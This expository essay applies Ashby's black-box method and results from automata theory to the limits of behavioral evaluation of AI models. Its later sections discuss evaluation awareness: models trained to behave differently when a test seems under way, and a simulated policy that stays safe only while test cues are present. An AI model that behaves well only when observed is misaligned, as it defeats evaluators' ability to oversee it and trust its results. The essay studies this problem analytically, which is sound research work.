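# Ashby's Black Box Method and the Behavioral Evaluation of AI Systems

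## What a black box is and how Ashby studied one

A black box is a system that an investigator studies only by choosing its inputs and observing its outputs. The idea comes from electrical engineering. Ashby (1956) generalized it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, asking what an experimenter can and cannot learn about a sealed system by acting on it and recording what it does.

The same question divides people who evaluate AI systems. They disagree about whether tests of behavior can establish that a system is safe, capable or aligned (meaning, roughly, that it pursues the goals its developers intended), or whether somebody has to look inside. An AI model is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it. Most testing is behavioral evaluation, in which the tester gives the model chosen questions or tasks and scores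 its responses without looking at its internals. A tester with white-box access can also read the weights and the activations, which are the values the model computes as it runs. Few writers on AI evaluation cite Ashby, but many make his argument, and his version is small enough to check by hand.

### Where the problem came from

W. Ross Ashby (1903–1972) was an English psychiatrist who directed research at Barnwood House, a mental hospital in Gloucester, when the book came out. His subject, cybernetics, is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby held that its question about any machine is "what does it do?", regardless of what the machine is made of.

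Ashby took the idea of the black box from engineers. In the standard form of the problem, an engineer is given a sealed box with input terminals, where they may apply any voltages or shocks they like, and output terminals, where they may observe what they can. They must then deduce what they can about the contents. Ashby reports that the problem sometimes arose literally, as when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. That person needed only enough evidence to choose between the two actions, not a full account of how the bomb-sight worked. A company that has tested a new AI model and must decide whether to release it is in roughly the same position.

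Historians agree that the black box concept came from engineering. According to Petrick's *Building the Black Box* (2020), cyberneticians of the 1950s and 1960s adopted a concept that electronic engineers had already described. The historian Peter Galison, in a 2003 interview with the magazine Cabinet, traced the term to radar work in the Second World War, when it meant a circuit that performed in a certain way without its user having to understand why.

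Cybernetics had also separated the study of behavior from the study of structure well before Ashby's book. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined a "behavioristic" approach that examines an object's output and the relation of that output to its input. They noted that it leaves out the object's specific structure and inner organization. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of wartime work on a device for predicting the path of enemy aircraft.

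### The method

Ashby begins by assuming nothing about the box, which he suggests might have just fallen from a flying saucer. The experimenter can act on it, for example by prodding it or shining a light on it, and can observe it, for example with a camera or a thermometer. Any real object can be acted on and observed in indefinitely many ways, so the experimenter has to choose, at least provisionally, which inputs to use and which outputs to observe.

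Ashby pictures the inputs as a set of levers, like the controls of a cooker, and the outputs as a row of dials. The state of the input is the positions of all the levers at a given moment, and the state of the output is the readings on all the dials, so each state may consist of many values. Everything the experimenter later concludes is relative to the choice of inputs and outputs. An AI evaluator makes the same kind of choice in deciding whether to vary only the user's question or also the standing instructions that come before it, and whether to save only the final answer or also every intermediate action.

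The experimenter then starts work and so becomes coupled to the box. They act on it, it acts on them and their instruments, and the two form a system with feedback. The experimenter's next move can therefore depend on the last reading, as when a tester reads a chatbot's reply before writing the next message.

At each moment the experimenter writes down the states of the input and output, producing a time-ordered record that Ashby calls a "protocol". He imagines how the record for the box from the flying saucer might begin. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing, and the box emits a steady hum at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 they push over a switch marked K, and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 they accidentally press a button marked "!" and the box gets 20°C hotter. Doing nothing and pressing the button by accident both count as inputs. Ashby adds that a psychiatric interview can be recorded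 in the same form, with the questions as inputs and the answers as outputs. By the same reasoning, a saved conversation with a chatbot is also a record.

Ashby remarks that nobody can perform the same experiment twice, any more than they can step twice into the same river. They can only perform another one that differs in ways people agree to neglect. A tester who sends a model the same prompt on Monday and on Thursday, and treats the two runs as one experiment repeated, has decided that the day does not matter. Usually it doesn't, but the tester cannot justify that decision from the record unless somebody has varied the day.

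Ashby says that he has deliberately left skill in choosing inputs out of the method so far. An experimenter who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one way of working the levers over another, so setting them by throws of a die is as defensible as anything else. Once experimenters have worked with boxes of the same class, they may be able to use that experience to choose a method that explores the unknown part faster. AI evaluators are nearly always in this better position because they know a good deal about earlier models, and hardly any of them would test a new model by typing random characters. But how good their choice of tests is depends on how closely the new model resembles the earlier ones.

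### A record of 17 steps

Ashby works through a small example. The box has two input states, α and β, and four output states, f, g, h and j. An experimenter has kept this record:

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | α | α | α | α | β | β | β | α |
| State | g | j | f | f | f | f | h | h | h |

The remaining eight moments follow on directly:

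| Moment | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | α | β | α | β | β | α | β | α |
| State | j | f | h | j | f | h | j | f |

Each pair of consecutive moments gives one transition. At moment 1 the input is α and the box is in state g, and at moment 2 the box is in state j, so g under α led to j. The input is still α at moment 2, and at moment 3 the box is in state f, so j under α led to f. Only the box's states need explaining, because the experimenter chooses the inputs. We therefore learn nothing about the box from the fact that β sometimes follows α.

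Seventeen moments give sixteen transitions. The experimenter sorts them, first by the input at the time and then by the state the box was leaving:

| Input | From f | From g | From h | From j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | to f (3 times) | to j (once) | to j (3 times) | to f (twice) |
| β | to h (3 times) | not observed | to h (twice) | to f (twice) |

The experimenter next checks whether the box is determinate, meaning that its present state and input always lead to the same next state. If the box had gone from h under α to j on one occasion and to f on another, the cell for h under α would contain two different letters and the box would have failed. No cell contains two different letters, so the experimenter can drop the counts. This leaves the transition table, which gives the next state for each state under each input (Ashby's term is "canonical representation").

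Even this small table lets the experimenter predict what the box will do. If the input stays at α, the box settles at f within two steps, wherever it starts. If the input stays at β, the box settles at h, at least from the three states that the experimenter has tried under β. The experimenter can also predict the result of sequences that do not appear in the record. For example, starting from f, the inputs β, α, α, β should take the box through h, j and f, then back to h.

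The cell for g under β is blank because the box was at g only at moment 1, when the input was α. None of the observed transitions leads back to g, so the experimenter has no known way to return the box to that state and try β. Ashby calls such a state inaccessible.

In one exercise, Ashby asks how long a record must be. With *m* input states and *n* output states, the table has *m* × *n* cells. Each transition starts from one state under one input, so it can fill at most one new cell. A complete table therefore needs at least *m* × *n* observed transitions, and so a record of at least *m* × *n* + 1 moments, because the last moment has no successor. Here the minimum is 8 transitions.

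The actual record has 16 transitions and fills 7 cells, the last of them at the thirteenth transition. Starting from g and setting the input in turn to α, α, α, β, β, α and β would fill the same cells in 7 transitions, taking the box through j, f, f, h, h and j to f. But only someone who already had the table could have planned that run. It would also assume that the box is determinate without testing it, because a test requires repeating the same state and input to see whether the same state follows. Even in the longer record, the entry for g under α rests on a single observation.

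The minimum number of observations needed to fill in a black box's table grows quickly. In 1948 Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. One part of it, made up of a two-position relay and four switches with 25 positions each, had 2 × 25 × 25 × 25 × 25 = 781,250 states. At one transition per second, filling in a single row of that part's table would take at least nine days. With a language model, the inputs are a bigger problem than the states, because there are 10³⁰ possible ten-word prompts even with a vocabulary of only a thousand words. Nobody will ever fill in that table, so behavioral evaluation of AI always covers only a sample of its entries.

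### When the box fails the check

Another of Ashby's exercises describes a system with only one input state that produces the sequence D G A H C L H C L H C F C. The system is not determinate, because C is followed by L the first two times and then by F. This inconsistency appears only at the twelfth letter. Up to the eleventh, every state that recurs has the same successor each time, so an experimenter who stopped there would have written down a consistent table. A consistent record therefore supports determinacy only for the period it covers.

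An experimenter whose box fails can take more variables into account and see whether the enlarged system passes. Ashby's example is a chemist whose results look erratic until the chemist allows for traces of chloride. Ashby thinks much research consists of such searches.

One of his exercises can show how the repair works. The box has two dials, x and y, each reading 0, 1 or 2, and a record of 25 moments. If the experimenter had written down only x, the box would look disorderly, because with the input at α, a reading of 1 on x leads to 0 at one point in the record, to 2 at another and to 1 at a third. Recording y as well removes the apparent disorder. With the same input, x moves from 1 to 0 when y is 1, moves from 1 to 2 when y is 2, and stays at 1 when y is 0. All 24 transitions are consistent when both dials are recorded. In Ashby's terms, an experimenter who adds a dial has a new box,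 with its own record.

When adding variables doesn't make single steps predictable, the experimenter can look for stable statistics instead. They cut a long record into sections and check whether they can predict the averages in one section from those in the section before. The box may behave as a Markov chain, a process in which the present state determines the probability of each next state but not which one occurs. Evaluators of language models commonly work this way, because a model normally picks its words at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce different replies. They run a prompt many times and report a rate. A rate is knowledge about the box, but it is weaker than a table and is of little use for predicting the next run.

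### What an experimenter can get out of the record

Ashby then draws what he calls the fundamental deduction. Once the inputs and outputs are given, everything that anyone can know about a black box can be obtained by re-coding the record, "all that, and nothing more", because the record holds everything that passed between the experimenter and the box. The transition table, for example, re-codes the record by reordering the same sixteen observations and removing the repeats. A benchmark score is a drastic re-coding that reduces thousands of exchanges to the share that a grader marked correct.

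Ashby means this partly as a defense of experiment. The experimenter who sorts a record into a table has used no "borrowed" knowledge, so the table overrides any expectation it contradicts. The same deduction also limits what testers may claim. Ashby says only that the pattern in his table held throughout the record. Anyone who predicts that it will hold tomorrow, or guesses at the blank cell, is adding an assumption from outside the record, though it may be a reasonable one. An evaluator who says that a model behaved well in testing is re-coding the record, but predicting that it will behave well with the public assumes that the public's inputs resemble the test inputs, which needs evidence of its own.

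Some conclusions require very little beyond the record itself. Near the end of the book, Ashby imagines a "talking Black Box" that persistently gives correct answers to difficult problems, and says we could hardly deny it the behavioral equivalent of high intelligence. That is a judgment about capability, and correct answers in the record are direct evidence for it. A claim that a box will never do a particular thing is harder to support, because the evidence against it might lie in a cell of the record that nobody has filled.

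The procedure also assumes that the observer can see everything that pertains to the box's state, like a ship's engineer in front of a complete set of dials. Ashby states this assumption only when he is about to drop it. Until then, the letters f, g, h and j each stand for a whole state of the box. "State" here means whatever, together with the input, determines the next step. It does not mean the wiring, and boxes with different mechanisms can share a transition table.

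The check for determinacy depends on the dials showing the box's whole state. If they do, two identical readings under the same input must have the same successor, and any exception proves that the box is not determinate. If a dial is missing, two identical readings may hide different states, so an exception might mean only that the experimenter has not seen enough. A psychiatric interview has this problem. It fits the form of the record, as questions and answers in order of time, but a patient's answers are not the patient's whole state. Ashby himself says that the psychologist's subject is largely a system that nobody can wholly observe. A tester who has only a chatbot's replies also cannot assume that they show the system's whole state.

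## What tests from outside cannot settle

An experimenter who can see every dial and has filled in the whole transition table still does not know how the box works inside.

### Different mechanisms, same behavior

Ashby takes one example from the mathematician Claude Shannon's work on networks of relays, which are switches operated by electromagnets. Suppose a box contains two relays, X and Y, and conducts current only when both are energized. The simplest network that does this has two contacts in series, one that X closes and one that Y closes. An engineer could get the same behavior by wiring two such pairs in parallel, or by following the X contact with two parallel contacts, one that Y closes and one that X opens. The contact that X opens makes no difference, because current can reach it only when X is energized, which is when it is open. Shannon showed that indefinitely many networks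 can produce any given behavior. An experimenter who tries all four combinations of X and Y therefore has a complete record of the box's behavior but still cannot tell which network is inside.

Ashby also compares two machines that have no physical parts in common. In the mechanical one, the experimenter turns an axle, which pulls through a spring on a heavy wheel. The wheel turns in a trough of liquid that slows it by friction, and a dial shows how far it has turned. In the electrical one, the experimenter sets the voltage across a coil, a resistor and a capacitor connected in series, and a meter shows the total charge that has passed. Both machines obey an equation of the same form:

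*a*·*z*″ + *b*·*z*′ + *c*·*z* = *w*

Here *w* is the input (suitably scaled), *z* is the output, *z*′ is the output's rate of change, and *z*″ is the rate of change of *z*′. In the mechanical machine, *a* is the wheel's inertia, *b* the friction and *c* the stiffness of the spring. In the electrical one, *a* is the coil's inductance, *b* the resistance and *c* the reciprocal of the capacitance. If the builder matches these numbers and both machines start from rest, any sequence of inputs, however long, gives the same readings on both. Ashby writes that, with their middles covered, the two are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests".

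He calls such machines isomorphic, which has an exact meaning for machines with transition tables. Two machines are isomorphic if someone can turn one table into the other by relabeling the inputs and states one for one. Ashby gives a small pair to practice on:

| Machine M | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input α | a | c | d | c |
| Input β | b | a | d | c |

| Machine N | From g | From h | From j | From k |
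|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input δ | k | j | h | g |
| Input ε | k | h | g | g |

The tables look unrelated, but N becomes M if we rename δ as β, ε as α, and g, h, j and k as c, a, b and d. For example, N stays at h under ε, just as M stays at a under α. The other seven entries match too.

A complete table therefore specifies a machine only up to an isomorphism, so no amount of behavioral evidence can identify the mechanism. This is not a problem for someone who only wants the right output. Engineers take advantage of it when they build a circuit to calculate what a heavy machine will do, since the circuit is easier to handle. It matters more to someone who has to repair the box or predict what it will do outside the tested range. Ashby warns that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range. If somebody turns the axle hard enough, the spring will snap, but nothing in the circuit has to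 fail at the corresponding voltage.

The limit also depends on the choice of inputs and outputs. An experimenter who weighed the two machines, or held a magnet to them, could probably tell them apart, but would then be studying a new box. The diagram of connections inside a single object also depends on this choice. A radio has one diagram for someone who applies voltages and another for someone who pushes on the parts, because an insulator connects two parts mechanically but separates them electrically.

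### Hidden variables and "memory"

So far the experimenter has been able to observe every variable in the box. Ashby shows what changes when one is hidden, using a box made of two interacting parts, A and Z, which both receive the same input. A shows a particular behavior, B, only when the input is α while Z is in state y, and Z is in state y only if the input was µ one step earlier.

One observer can see both A and Z, and reports that B appears whenever the input is α and Z is at y, so the box's present state explains its behavior. A second observer can see A and the input but not Z. The box at first looks unreliable to this observer, because α sometimes produces B and sometimes doesn't. Looking further back in the record, the second observer finds that α produces B exactly when µ came just before it. This observer can now predict the box, but only by taking its past into account, and so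 says that it has a memory.

Ashby thinks the two observers need not argue about whether the memory is real, because they are describing different systems, one that includes Z and one that does not. Knowing that the input was µ a step ago is equivalent to knowing that Z is at y now. He concludes that memory is partly a relation between a system and an observer, and that people invoke it to make up for a variable they can't see.

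Suppose a tester who cannot see Z sends α a thousand times and never sends µ first. The tester will never see B, and more trials of α alone would not reveal it, though sending µ and then α once would. The record will still pass the check for determinacy, since α has had the same result every time. A hidden variable makes a record inconsistent only if it changes during the test. If it keeps one value throughout, the record is as consistent as that of a box with nothing hidden.

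How easily a tester finds B depends on how long a sequence of inputs it requires. If there are ten possible inputs and the tester picks them at random, any two consecutive steps have a 1 in 100 chance of being µ and then α, so B should appear fairly soon. If B required five particular inputs in a row, the chance at any point would be 1 in 100,000. If the tester has not thought of µ as an input, random choice will never produce it.

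The relevant event may also have happened long before the test. Ashby imagines visiting a friend whose dog runs to a corner and cringes when a car passes. The behavior makes no sense to the visitor until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. Past inputs can stand in for a hidden variable only if somebody recorded them, and the visitor has no record from before the visit.

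### States with no way back

Some gaps in a record remain because a state, such as g in the 17-step example, is inaccessible. In one of Ashby's cases, an investigator examining a new type of enemy mine sets it off. The record contains the transition that ended in the explosion, but no input will bring the mine back, so the investigator cannot repeat that step or find out what a different input would have done.

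Learning has the same effect, though less obviously. An animal that has been through an experiment is no longer untrained, and no simple manipulation will return it to that state. Psychologists get around this by using a new animal, which Ashby points out works because they are usually studying the species and not the individual. The substitution assumes that the second animal starts in the same state as the first in every way that matters, and a record of the first animal alone cannot show that.

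According to Ashby, an experimenter who has no replacement can either restrict the study to states they can move among freely, such as f, h and j in the 17-step example, or look for further inputs in the hope that one leads back to g.

The computer scientists Rivest and Schapire, in *Diversity-Based Inference of Finite Automata*, consider an experimenter who can neither reset nor replace the machine. If the machine has sets of states that it cannot leave, it will sooner or later enter one of them. From then on the experimenter can learn only about the states in that set, and anything they had not already learned about the other states stays unknown.

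### What a finite experiment leaves open

Even if none of these problems arises, the experimenter must stop at some point. The mathematician Edward Moore proved in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956) that after any finite experiment on a machine, there are other machines that would have given exactly the same results, although some further experiment would tell them apart from the first.

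Such a machine is easy to construct by adding a counter that advances by one at each moment to Ashby's four-state box. The new box follows the old table until moment 17, when Ashby's record ends, and then stays at f whatever the input. It has 69 internal states, 68 from combining 17 counter positions with the four original states and one for what happens afterwards. An experimenter with only the 17-step record cannot tell which box they have. Even after a thousand steps, they could not rule out a box with a longer counter. Resetting the box does not help, because the counter only has to outlast the longest single run.

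In *Building the Observer into the System*, Fields (2016) connects Moore's theorem to Ashby's black box and points out that many common machines, including alarm clocks, time bombs and ordinary computer programs, behave one way up to a certain moment and differently after it. Having a specification to test against does not remove the difficulty. Gargantini notes in *Conformance Testing* that for every test of whether a machine meets its specification, somebody could build a faulty machine that passes.

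### What a known bound on the states adds

The counter needs extra states, so an experimenter who knows how many states the box can have is in a much better position. According to Rivest and Schapire, E. Mark Gold showed in 1972 that an experimenter who can reset a machine and knows its number of states can identify it in a finite time. Xie and Dang state the general result in *Model-checking Driven Black-box Testing Algorithms for Systems with Unspecified Components* that a tester who knows the set of inputs and only an upper bound on the number of states can fully recover an equivalent internal structure.

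"Equivalent" here means that the recovered machine gives the same outputs as the real one for every sequence of inputs, and "structure" means the pattern of states and transitions. A tester who recovers this structure still does not learn whether the box contains springs or coils.

The bound helps because it limits how long the tests need to be. If two determinate machines have at most *n* states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2*n* − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. A tester who can reset the box and tries every sequence of that length can therefore determine how it would respond to any input sequence. For a box with two possible inputs and at most four states, this takes 2⁷ = 128 sequences of seven inputs.

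This result depends on several conditions. In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) assume a bound on the number of states, a known set of inputs, a reset and a determinate machine. Gargantini adds that the machine must not change during testing. Yannakakis (2006) gives a version that needs no reset but requires every state to be reachable from every other. Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues report that methods combining such learning with testing have found bugs in implementations of major network protocols.

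By Moore's theorem, though, tests cannot establish the bound on the number of states, so it has to come from knowledge of how the box was built. Even a true bound may be too large to use, since a device with only ten bytes of memory can have 2⁸⁰ states, or about 10²⁴.

Even a small bound on the number of states can leave a tester with a great deal of work. Peled and colleagues show this with a machine that behaves like a combination lock. Suppose a lock has ten digit keys and opens only after six correct digits in a row. Any wrong digit returns it to the start, and it gives no sign of progress, so until it opens it behaves exactly like a box whose keys are connected to nothing. The lock has just seven states, one for each number of correct digits entered so far, from zero to six. A tester who knows all of this but not the code may still need a million (10⁶) trials to open it, because every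 wrong code has the same result and so gives no hint about the right one.

At ten seconds per trial, a million trials take nearly four months. Each extra digit adds one state and multiplies the time by ten. In general, for a machine with *p* inputs and *n* states, a tester who wants to be certain may need on the order of *p*ⁿ⁻¹ steps. Yannakakis credits this result to Moore.

A machine with many states is not always hard to identify. Rivest and Schapire wrote a program that experimented on a simulated machine based on Rubik's Cube, with about 10¹⁹ states. It worked out the machine's structure in about two minutes on a computer of the time, after visiting only a tiny fraction of the states. The program succeeded because the cube is very regular, and many sequences of moves amount to the same test. Its guarantee, which allows a small chance of error, covers machines in which no input ever takes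 two different states to the same state. The lock is not such a machine, because a wrong digit sends several states back to the start. A tester who wants to use this method therefore needs some reason to think the box is more like the cube than the lock.

### Refuting a claim and verifying it

A tester may need a million trials to find out whether the lock ever opens, but someone with the code can show that it does with six key presses. One opening refutes the claim "this box never opens", while verifying it would require all million trials to fail.

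Torabi Dashti and Basin (2020), in *A Theory of Black-Box Tests*, turn this asymmetry into a general theorem. They divide requirements into prohibitions, which forbid some behavior, and obligations, which demand that the system be capable of some behavior. Tests can refute a prohibition but never verify it. For an obligation it is the other way around, since a single observation of the required behavior verifies it and no number of observations without it can refute it. (They set aside trivial requirements, which every system meets or none does.)

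Their argument relies on the fact that a test shows only that the system can do what it just did. A system that can behave in every possible way, and chooses unpredictably, could have produced any record the tester has. The tester can therefore never rule it out, even though it breaks every prohibition. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, because programs have too many possible inputs to try. Torabi Dashti and Basin's version is stronger because it holds even for a tester who could run infinitely many tests.

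If a coffee machine takes a coin and gives no coffee, most people would conclude that it has failed to meet its obligation. Torabi Dashti and Basin explain that people conclude this because they assume the machine is determinate, meaning that it always responds to a coin in the same way. People don't make that assumption about a slot machine. A slot machine that must be capable of paying out does not violate that requirement by taking a coin and paying nothing, even a thousand times.

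Determinacy is itself a prohibition, because it rules out two different results from the same state and input. Ashby's check can therefore refute determinacy but cannot conclusively establish it. Even the complete test of a box with a known number of states can verify that the box will never do certain things only because the tester already knows that the box is determinate and how many states it could have.

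Tests cannot refute some requirements in practice, even if they could in principle, because a tester must be able to see the violation in a finite time. A tester can refute "The machine never shows a red light" by seeing a red light, but cannot refute "The machine always responds eventually", because the response might still come however long the tester has waited.

### What sampling does establish

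Torabi Dashti and Basin leave probabilities out of their theory. A tester who uses them can infer from a run of successes how often the box is likely to fail, but not that it never fails.

Suppose a box fails in a fraction *p* of uses, and a tester runs *N* independent tests drawn from the conditions of use. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So a tester who sees no failures in *N* tests can give 3/*N* as a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 1,000 tests, the bound is about 0.3%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 tests would be less than 5%.

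The bound applies only to the conditions the tester sampled from. Suppose behavior B in Ashby's two-part box counts as a failure, and our earlier tester has sent α a thousand times without ever sending µ first. They can claim a failure rate below 0.3% for users who also never send µ before α. If µ comes before α in a tenth of real uses, the box will fail in those uses. Similarly, a thousand random codes will almost certainly leave the lock shut, and a bound of 0.3% is correct for people who guess at random, but someone who has the code will open it every time.

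The tests may also fail to be independent. If the tester never resets the box and a hidden variable keeps the same value throughout, a thousand tests provide no more evidence about the variable's other values than one test does.

When the sampling is sound, the remaining difficulty is the number of tests required. To support a claim that a box fails less than once in a million uses, a tester needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*N*, where *N* is the number of tests, so the tester needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim.

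## The argument over behavioral tests of AI

The case against relying on behavioral evaluation applies these limits to AI models:

1. Testing gives only a finite record of inputs and outputs.
2. The claim that a model is safe, aligned or intelligent concerns inputs that nobody has tested, or the model's inner organization.
3. The record therefore does not establish the claim.

The conclusion follows if "establish" means ruling out every alternative. A property is identifiable when the available evidence could distinguish it from every rival hypothesis, and Moore proved that a finite experiment can never rule out all rivals. Defenders of behavioral evaluation mostly answer that some important claims are not about untested inputs or inner organization, or that good evidence doesn't have to rule out every alternative.

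Ashby's name seldom comes up in this debate, and the writers who draw on him use parts of his work other than the black box. Šekrst (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?*, cites him for the idea that the same terms can describe brains and machines. She also discusses the Turing test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its conversation from a person's. She argues that this test and today's accuracy scores both measure behavior without settling whether anything understands. That is close to Ashby's conclusion, but she does not take it from his chapter on the black box. A forum post, *Do model evaluations fall prey to the Good(er) Regulator Theorem?*, uses a theorem of Conant and Ashby, which holds roughly that a good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The post treats an evaluator as a regulator and infers that evaluations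 must become more complicated as AI systems do.

### How an AI model compares with Ashby's box

A language model is in some ways easier to study as a black box than Ashby's examples. Nobody can restore an exploded mine or a trained rat to its earlier state, but anyone who has a model's weights can copy it exactly and start every test from the same point. While the weights stay fixed, the probabilities of the model's next word depend only on its context, the text it has received and produced so far. A tester who sees the whole context therefore sees the box's full state.

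The difficulty is the number of possible contexts. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts, and a tester who tried a billion per second would need about 3 × 10³³ years to try them all. The context has a maximum length, so the tester knows an upper bound on the number of states, but for a maximum of a million tokens that bound is about 10 to the power of five million.

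Many systems in use also include more than a model and a visible context. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with software tools, may keep notes from earlier sessions, and the company that deploys it may add instructions that the tester never sees. These notes and instructions are hidden variables. If the developer changes the weights, the tester is dealing with a new black box.

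### What a model can do and what it will never do

One success is enough to show that a model can do something, regardless of untested inputs or the model's inner organization. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published an example in December 2026. Its Zero Energy test is a simulated company network. AISI explains in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the design had passed a security review and that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). There were 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

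A single run would have refuted the claim that the model cannot do this, and the other eleven make luck an unlikely explanation. But the runs show only what the model can do under the test conditions. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra access at the start. Concluding that the model could break into a similar real network requires a small generalization from these results.

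An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy. That doesn't prove it incapable, because it might have succeeded with better tools, more time or different instructions. In Torabi Dashti and Basin's terms, breaking in is an obligation, which tests can verify but not refute.

"This model will never help anyone attack a network" is a prohibition, so the argument applies to it in full. Running *N* tests without a failure still supports the 3/*N* bound on the failure rate, but that bound may not be low enough for a widely used model. If people send it a billion prompts a day, a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day.

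### Goals, understanding and experience

Whether tests can show that a model understands something depends on what "understands" means. If understanding French means responding appropriately to French, the claim is about behavior, and the only problem is that there are a great many inputs to test. If it means producing those responses by the right kind of process, even a complete transition table might not settle the question, because different mechanisms can produce the same table.

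In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block gave a well-known argument for the process view, which *Beyond Behavior* (Konigsberg, 2026) restates. Suppose a machine contains an enormous table that lists one sensible reply to every possible conversation up to some maximum length. The machine finds the conversation so far in the table and prints the reply next to it. Within that length, no questioner could tell the machine from an intelligent speaker, even though it only looks up replies. If we are unwilling to call this machine intelligent, then intelligence must depend partly on how a system produces its answers, and behavior alone cannot establish it.

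Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, take the behaviorist side. They want to judge a system strictly by its responses to inputs, so that nobody can dismiss a machine merely because it doesn't think as humans do. They accept that a lookup table can be perfectly skilled at a small task without any intelligence, so they also require a system to learn, store knowledge and reason. These requirements don't clearly exclude Block's machine, because its replies depend on the whole conversation. If a questioner taught it a new game, its next replies would be those of someone who had learned the game. Sritriratanarak and Garcia could call the machine intelligent, which would be consistent with judging systems by their responses. But their definition of reasoning refers to a system's "internal world-model", which a tester cannot observe from outside.

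In practice, nobody could build Block's table. Covering just the first ten tokens of a conversation would take 10⁵⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. A real system that answers a wide range of new questions well must therefore be working out many of its answers, and its behavior is good evidence of that. The behavior does not settle which procedure the system uses or whether that procedure counts as "understanding".

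The dispute over definitions is wider for conscious experience. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) sort theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. The levels run from outward behavior, through computation and physical causal structure, to the organism and its relation to its environment. On a theory that treats behavior as critical, a full enough record of behavior would settle whether a system is conscious. On the others, one of two systems with identical behavior might be conscious and the other not. In illustrative calculations for current language models, Chandaria and colleagues obtained probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8. The result depended as much on how they weighted the levels as on how they interpreted the evidence. They warn against treating these numbers as an established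 range.

### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

Alignment can also mean either a pattern of behavior or something internal. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) treats alignment as a hidden property that determines how a model would behave in every possible situation. Without citing Ashby, he formalizes the argument against behavioral evaluation as a theorem.

In his setup, a history is a record of the tester's inputs and the model's responses. An alignment hypothesis specifies how the model would respond after every possible history. The model may also receive a signal, *z*, that is correlated with whether a test is under way. If its behavior depends on *z*, the model has evaluation awareness, which in this sense requires no conscious recognition of the test. The theorem makes three assumptions:

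- The tester observes behavior on only a finite set of histories.
- The possible hypotheses include some on which behavior depends on *z*.
- Two of the hypotheses agree on every tested history but disagree on some others.

It concludes that no test using those histories can tell which of the two hypotheses is true.

The proof starts from the probability of a tested history, which is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and of the model's responses, averaged over the possible values of *z*. The tester's probabilities are the same under both hypotheses, and by assumption the model's are too. Every possible record is therefore equally likely under both, so no interpretation of the record can favor one hypothesis over the other.

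One objection is that the premises nearly contain the conclusion. If two models behave identically in every test, then of course the tests cannot distinguish them. The proof also does not depend on evaluation awareness. It works just as well for two models that cannot detect tests, provided they differ on some untested prompt. Santos-Grueiro calls his result conditional and says that it does not make behavioral evaluation useless. The result's main value is in showing that a defender of behavioral evaluation has to deny that a badly behaved model could realistically match a good one on every test.

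Researchers have deliberately trained models to behave differently when a test appears to be under way. These models provide little evidence about how often ordinary training would produce the same behavior.

### How far behavior can change outside the test

Evaluation awareness undermines sampling. If a model behaves well because of a cue that every test contains, more tests with the same cue will not show how it behaves without that cue.

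Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which an agent must cross a 10 × 10 grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In deployment, they are present only half the time. One policy avoids the lava regardless. The other follows the safe path when the density of guardrails is above 0.9, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. He ran 10⁵ episodes of each policy in each setting, with these failure rates:

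| Policy | Under test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut when guardrails are sparse | 0.008% | 48.381% |

The policy that takes shortcuts failed 8 times in 100,000 test episodes, and the safe policy failed 9 times. If the tests had been a fair sample of deployment, 8 failures would have put the 95% upper bound on the shortcut policy's failure rate at about 0.014%. The actual rate in deployment was more than 3,000 times higher.

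Santos-Grueiro wrote both policies himself, so the simulation doesn't show how common such behavior is. The tester could also have exposed the shortcuts within a few episodes by removing the guardrails from some test layouts, but would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

He also derives a limit on how much behavior can differ between testing and deployment:

*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

*V* is the largest difference between the two settings in the probability of any set of actions. *I* is the information that the model's observations carry about which setting it is in, measured in nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). If the two settings are equally likely, *I* ranges from 0, when the observations carry no information about the setting, to about 0.69, when they always identify it. The limit holds because the setting can affect the model's actions only through what the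 model observes, so the actions cannot carry more information about the setting than the observations do.

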